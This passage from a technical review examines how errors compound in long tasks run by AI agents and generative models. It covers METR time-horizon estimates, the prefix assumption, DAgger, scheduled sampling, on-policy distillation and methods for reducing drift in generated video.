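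Even with repeated runs, we can draw conclusions about what happens within a task only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and tested it with a chain of simple arithmetic steps. The model receives a starting number and two lists, multiplies the number by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in the other, and repeats with the next entries. Zhao gave the reasoning model Qwen3-8B 100 such problems, eight times each, in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps.

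The same steps were harder as part of a longer task. In the short version, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right, compared with 573 in the long version. In a later experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The effect was even larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, in tasks of 48 and 96 steps.

The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct value at step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its failure rate returned to the level of the short version. Splitting a long task can therefore help, but a person or a program has to verify the value at the split.

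The result comes from two open models on one artificial kind of problem, so it doesn't show that METR's longer tasks are harder from the start. But it does show that the prefix assumption can fail. If longer tasks are harder from the start, estimates from finished tasks overstate how much the failure rate rises within a task. So there is only weak evidence that agents fail either more or less often as they go on. Benchmark designers could get better evidence by recording whether each run is still correct at fixed points during the task.

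A single failure rate per minute is also unlikely to hold across different kinds of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

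### How long the tasks have become

The length of tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon in early 2025 was about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

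These lengths are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated rather than measured how long those tasks take humans. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally difficult for AI, so increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

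Benchmark tasks also have answers that a program can check, while everyday work often doesn't. Faisal notes that the models still fell short of people on work that requires judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of task length based on METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models could handle in the company's own work, and 41 times as long for Google.

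Even with these reservations, the growth in time horizons rules out the strong form of the p^n argument, that long outputs must fail. Under a constant failure rate, a one-hour horizon implies about a 1.2% chance of failure per minute of human working time, and a 40-hour horizon implies 0.03%. The formula limits length only if p stops rising, which has not happened so far.

The figures also suggest that agents recover from many of their mistakes. An agent that could never correct a mistake would have to err on fewer than 0.07% of its steps to complete a 1,000-step task half the time. If it wrote a million tokens during the task, the chance of any one token ruining the task could be no more than about one in 1.4 million. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied erred on 3% to 5% of steps even when the previous step was correct. Newer models probably err less often, but going from 3% to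 0.07% would take a fortyfold reduction.

Only the argument's warning about reliability still holds. With a constant failure rate, an agent that completes 40-hour tasks 50% of the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. If k were 0.6, as in the analysis that changed Ord's mind, that limit would be about two minutes.

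## Training a model on its own outputs

A model trained only on recordings is not trained on the inputs that its own mistakes lead to. Researchers in several fields address this by running the model, collecting the inputs it produces, and training it to respond well to those too. AlphaFold 2's training on its own drafts is an easy case, because the correct structure is the same however bad the draft is. In most other loops, it is harder to decide what the right response to a wrong input is.

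### DAgger

The best-known version is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues developed for imitation learning. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the expert gives the action it would have chosen in each state the policy reached.
3. These labelled states join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
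4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and a validation test picks the best policy of the series.

Optionally, the expert takes over at random for some of the steps in each run, and its share shrinks from round to round.

DAgger can limit ε′, a policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself, and therefore the bound uTε′ on the policy's extra cost. The proof treats training as a repeated game in which a learner picks a policy, finds out its loss and picks again. In DAgger, the loss in each round is the policy's error on the states it has just visited. A *no-regret* method is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Suppose one policy fits all the collected data with an error of 1%, and the learner's average loss is within 0.2 percentage points of that. The policies then had an average error of at most 1.2% on their own states, so at least one of them has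 an ε′ of 1.2% or less.

The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task and the severity of a single mistake. The proof also assumes a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex. If no available policy can match the expert on the collected states, the 1% in the example becomes large and the guarantee is of little use.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. As with the video-game driver that Bagnell describes, the policy was a linear formula, and training it on more of a human expert's laps did not help. The laps were much alike and showed few recoveries from mistakes. DAgger added about 1,000 labelled images per round. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never fell after 15. A linear formula was therefore good enough to keep the kart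 on the track, even if it could not copy the person's steering exactly.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recorded play included no examples of getting free. DAgger's policies got stuck during training and learned to escape, and they covered about 3,000 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300. They did slightly better (3,030 against 2,980) when the expert controlled some steps in the early rounds, with its share halving each round. Without the expert's control, Mario may have been stuck in the same place in much of the early data.

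### The right answer in a state that should not have occurred

An expert driver can say how to steer from anywhere on the road, but a forecasting model usually has to be trained from only a recording of what happened. Two methods from the mid-2010s, Data as Demonstrator and hallucinated replay, therefore add the model's predicted states to the training inputs and use the next recorded state as the target.

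Suppose a system halves its state at each step, so a recording contains 8, 4 and 2, but the model predicts 5 instead of 4. The new training example pairs 5 with 2, which trains the model to return to the recorded trajectory. But the real system would go from 5 to 2.5, so the example misdescribes the system and conflicts with any other recording in which 5 occurs. Because 4 and 5 now both lead to 2, the examples also imply a gain of 0 where the true gain is 0.5. In a chaotic system, such targets would train the model to shrink differences that the real system enlarges.

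If the system is a simulator, restarting it from 5 gives the correct target of 2.5, and the error then shrinks at the system's own rate.

The conflict can arise even in a deterministic system if the model's input leaves out part of the state. *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho, 2026) gives an example in which the input (0, 1) occurs both in the recordings, where the next value is −1, and in a rollout, where the next value should be +1. If the two cases are equally common, the best single prediction is 0, which is off by 1 in both. Tagging each number as observed or generated resolves the conflict.

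### Losses over several steps

A *multi-step loss* scores a whole rollout against the recording instead of labelling each predicted state separately. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, define it as

α₁·(error after one step) + α₂·(error after two steps) + … + α_h·(error after h steps)

where the weights α add up to 1. Data as Demonstrator and hallucinated replay treat a predicted state as a fixed input. Training on a multi-step loss also changes the earlier predictions that led to it.

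Training a model on its own outputs helps most when measurements are noisy. Suppose a system starts at 1 and multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step. The next two measurements should be 0.9 and 0.81, but noise makes them 0.95 and 0.86. Estimating the multiplier from the first measurement gives 0.95. Estimating it from the second gives the square root of 0.86, or 0.927, which is about half as far from the true value. With a lot of noise, the second estimate becomes biased. In simulations by Benechehab and colleagues, giving the two steps equal weight reduced the variance without a noticeable bias. When the system was free of noise, ordinary one-step models were hard to improve on.

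Two earlier studies found that multi-step losses help only over two to five steps. Benechehab and colleagues suspect this was because those studies weighted every step equally. Errors usually grow along a rollout, so the last steps can dominate an equally weighted loss.

Computing the loss over more steps also has drawbacks. Backpropagating through a 50-step rollout takes about 50 times the memory of a single step. The gradient also depends on the loop's gain. If the model multiplies its state by θ at each step, starting from 1, a small change in θ changes the 50-step prediction by 50·θ^49 times as much. This factor is about 5,300 when θ is 1.1 and 0.29 when θ is 0.9. Training can therefore become unstable in the loops that most need correcting. DAgger avoids both problems because it treats the collected states as ordinary inputs.

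A third drawback is blurring, which also affects weather models trained on longer forecasts. Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit one of two towns with equal probability. Forecasting the full storm in one town gives an expected total squared error of 100, because the forecast is perfect half the time and otherwise wrong by 10 in both towns. Forecasting a strength of 5 in both towns always gives an error of 50. Outcomes become more uncertain as the rollout gets longer, which increases the advantage of a blurred forecast under this loss.

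### Scheduled sampling and its flaw

*Scheduled sampling*, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, applies the idea to sequence models to counter exposure bias. Some input words come from the model instead of the real text, and their share rises during training. The target is still the next word of the real text.

Ferenc Huszár proved in the same year that this objective is *inconsistent*, which means that training would not produce the right probabilities even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Suppose half of all texts are "good morning" and the other half are "happy birthday". During training, the model supplies the first word in a fraction q of the examples. When it writes "good", the real text is "happy birthday" half the time, and in those cases the target for the second word is "birthday". The model learns to write "birthday" after "good" with probability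 q/2. If q is 0.5, a quarter of its texts that start with "good" continue as "good birthday", which never occurs in the data.

This problem doesn't arise when something outside the sequence determines the correct output. Ross and colleagues also used DAgger to train a simple linear classifier to read handwritten words letter by letter, using each predicted letter to help predict the next. A wrong guess at one letter doesn't change which letter is in the next image, so the training target was always correct. The classifier's accuracy was 83.6% when it was trained with the correct previous letters and 85.5% when it was trained with DAgger.

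In numerical forecasting, scheduled sampling has mixed results. Green and colleagues compared it with teacher forcing on three datasets. Scheduled sampling cut the rollout error by 3% to 11% on one, raised it by 4% to 7% on another and made no clear difference on the third. On the dataset where the error rose, adding a tag that marks generated values brought the average error 4% to 14% below that of teacher forcing, though results varied between runs. On the third dataset, the tag made early predictions much worse on average.

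Green and colleagues also found that training on a fixed set of rollout states did not fully explain the gains. On the dataset where the tag helped most, the model trained with it also tended to reach states from which every model they tested could predict more easily. Correcting a model changes the inputs it later receives, so a fixed set of its old mistakes soon becomes outdated.

### On-policy distillation

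A stronger language model can play the part of DAgger's expert. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each token, given everything the student has written so far. Training lowers the average of

log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

summed over the tokens the student wrote. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the term is about 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. Once a student has written "good", the teacher favours "morning", so the conflict in scheduled sampling disappears. In practice, training treats the text so far as fixed, which avoids calculating back through the whole answer.

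*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a student with 4 billion parameters improved its average score on five mathematics and programming tests from 38.9 to 55.3 after distillation from a teacher with 30 billion parameters, which scored 68.7. The 38.9 is the student's score before this training, so the improvement doesn't isolate the benefit of training on the student's own text.

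Compressed models provide a clearer test. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed language models to less than three bits per weight, then retrained them with teacher forcing. The retrained models kept 86% of the original performance on short questions that required no writing. On tests that required written answers, they kept 56% when the original model's answers averaged about 130 tokens, 27% at about 410 tokens and 16% at about 3,200. The tests with longer answers were also harder, but the way the models failed suggests that feeding their own outputs back in contributed to the decline. On one set of mathematics problems, 70% of the smallest retrained model's answers ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12% for the original, and 95% reached the length limit.

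Chen and colleagues then added on-policy distillation. Repetitive endings fell to 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original model's 27.2%. Across four models and two levels of compression, mathematics performance rose from 35% to 70% of the original models' level. Extra teacher-forced training with the same number of updates helped much less. However, the new stage also rewarded correct final answers, so the teacher's guidance may not explain all of the improvement. The teacher-forced stage was also necessary, because before it the compressed models scored almost nothing and their outputs were too poor to be worth correcting.

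### When the teacher becomes unreliable

The teacher is also a language model, and unfamiliar or faulty text can lower its accuracy, much as a model's own errors do in the self-conditioning effect. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* tested this by having a teacher finish answers that a much weaker student had begun. As the student's part got longer, the teacher's accuracy fell quickly towards the student's. Its feedback on late tokens was therefore of little use, and training on only the last 30% of each answer taught the student almost nothing. Training on only the first 30% worked about as well as training on the whole answer.

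The paper's remedy gives each token less weight the more the teacher and student have disagreed earlier in the answer. This mostly made training faster. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 49.3 on a mathematics competition after ten training steps, compared with 42.4 without the remedy. By the end of training, the student scored 49.7 with it and 48.0 without it.

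Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the teacher's problem *reversed exposure bias*. They found that the teacher mostly lowers the probability of the student's tokens without indicating a better continuation. In their method, the teacher checks each reasoning step and allows small departures, especially where its own predictions are uncertain. When a step is too unlikely, the method returns to where the student began to go wrong, and the teacher continues from there. The training text keeps the student's wrong steps and adds the teacher's correction after them, so the student learns to recover. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

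The same trade-off applies to language-model agents over whole sequences of actions. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) partly returns to teacher forcing. The student chooses an action at one point in a history that the teacher recorded earlier, and training uses early points more often than late ones. The student is never trained on the results of its own earlier actions, yet it matched or outperformed students trained on fully self-generated histories. It did better on mathematics when the teacher was much stronger than the student, and about equally well on search tasks, where the teacher stayed reliable. Training also needed no live software and was at least four times faster per rollout.

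### How generated video drifts

Many video models generate a few frames at a time, starting from random noise and using the earlier frames as context. If a model was trained with ordinary teacher forcing, its videos can deteriorate within seconds, a problem researchers call *drift*. Colours become too strong, textures smooth out and objects lose their shape.

Self Forcing, a 2025 method, trains the model on its own rollouts. There is no single correct next frame after a faulty one, so the method compares whole clips, training the model until its clips, as a group, resemble those of a teacher. The teacher generates all frames of a clip together, so it has no feedback loop in which to drift. This kind of objective doesn't reward averaging two possible futures into a blur, but it can favour a few safe outcomes over the full variety. In *BAgger*, Po, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that Self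 Forcing produced sharp frames but that its long videos gradually slowed almost to a standstill. They also note that it requires a large teacher (14 billion parameters for a student of 1.3 billion) and backpropagation through the whole rollout.

Drift can return when the video runs longer than the training rollouts. *LongForcing* (2026) gives two reasons: training on five-second rollouts can't penalise a fault that first appears after eight seconds, and checking short windows doesn't determine how they fit together. For example, if each frame of a two-frame video is equally likely to be black or white, checking single frames can't distinguish a model that always keeps the colour from one that always changes it.

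LongForcing extends the final stage of training to rollouts of 321 frames, or about 20 seconds, with a teacher trained on clips of that length. After 59 seconds of video, the 321-frame version had a drift score of 31.9, compared with 67.5 for the version trained on 81 frames. Human judges preferred the 321-frame version in 72% of comparisons and the 81-frame version in 16%. In a model that responds to a player's controls, the score for following those controls over a minute rose from 64 to 88.

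However, training on 161 frames gave worse results than training on 81 on several measures, including control, where it scored 56. Each length had a separately trained teacher, so differences between the teachers may partly explain this. Preparing the long teachers also took a lot of compute, with 32 GPUs for the text-to-video model and 256 for the interactive one.

A video that runs past the length used in training can stay good only if the model recovers from degraded frames. If it does, the share of bad stretches levels off instead of approaching 100%, as happens when an agent can repair its mistakes.

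### Teaching a video model to recover

BAgger trains a video model to recover from its own errors by playing its generated videos backwards. A rollout starts from real frames and gets worse, so the reversed video starts with degraded frames and ends with real ones. The model learns to continue from the bad frames towards the good ones, with a text prompt that describes the video as reversed. As in DAgger, each round adds new rollouts to the data. The method needs no expert or teacher, but it assumes that a reversed video is still plausible.

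Po and colleagues measured drift in 50-second videos as the average image quality of the first fifth minus that of the whole video. Drift was 7.3 points before the corrections, 11.8 after one round, 5.9 after two and 3.6 after three. The first round overcorrected and left the colours too pale. The final version scored higher than Self Forcing for motion (88 against 74) but lower for the quality of single frames (59 against 65).

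*Clean Forcing* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own predictions from clean histories as training targets. Given the same half-finished frames, the frozen model made different predictions from a clean history and a drifted one. About 95% of that difference stayed the same when the random noise changed, so a small add-on network could learn to correct it. The add-on has 5.9 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model's size, and is trained to make the model's prediction from a drifted history match its prediction from the clean one. A second stage collects new rollouts with the correction switched on, as in DAgger, and penalises errors that a prediction causes in the next group of frames. The model can generate the clean histories itself, because it doesn't drift when it generates a five-second clip all at once.

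The table gives their results for 50-second videos, using the same measure of drift. The motion score shows whether a method has simply frozen the picture.

| Method | Drift | Motion score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 11.3 | 30 |
| Adding noise to the earlier frames | 12.1 | 32 |
| Stronger guidance from the earlier frames | 20.6 | 1 |
| Clean Forcing, no real videos | 1.7 | 48 |
| Clean Forcing, 40 real clips added | −0.2 | 49 |
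| Self Forcing | 1.1 | 40 |

Training took about a day on one GPU. However, the correction works only for the kind of error it learned. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to Self Forcing's model, which already drifted little, drift rose from 1.1 to 8.3. The difference between clean and drifted histories was less consistent and about ten times smaller in that model, so small errors in the correction outweighed the benefit.

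Low drift can also come from predicting too little change. In Wang and colleagues' tests, settings with less drift generally also kept the scene closer to its opening. Self Forcing had similarly low drift, but its scenes changed more over time. The researchers tried to encourage change by letting the teacher use future frames as well as past ones. The scenes then developed further, but the videos became visibly blurred because the model had to predict a future that its own input did not determine.
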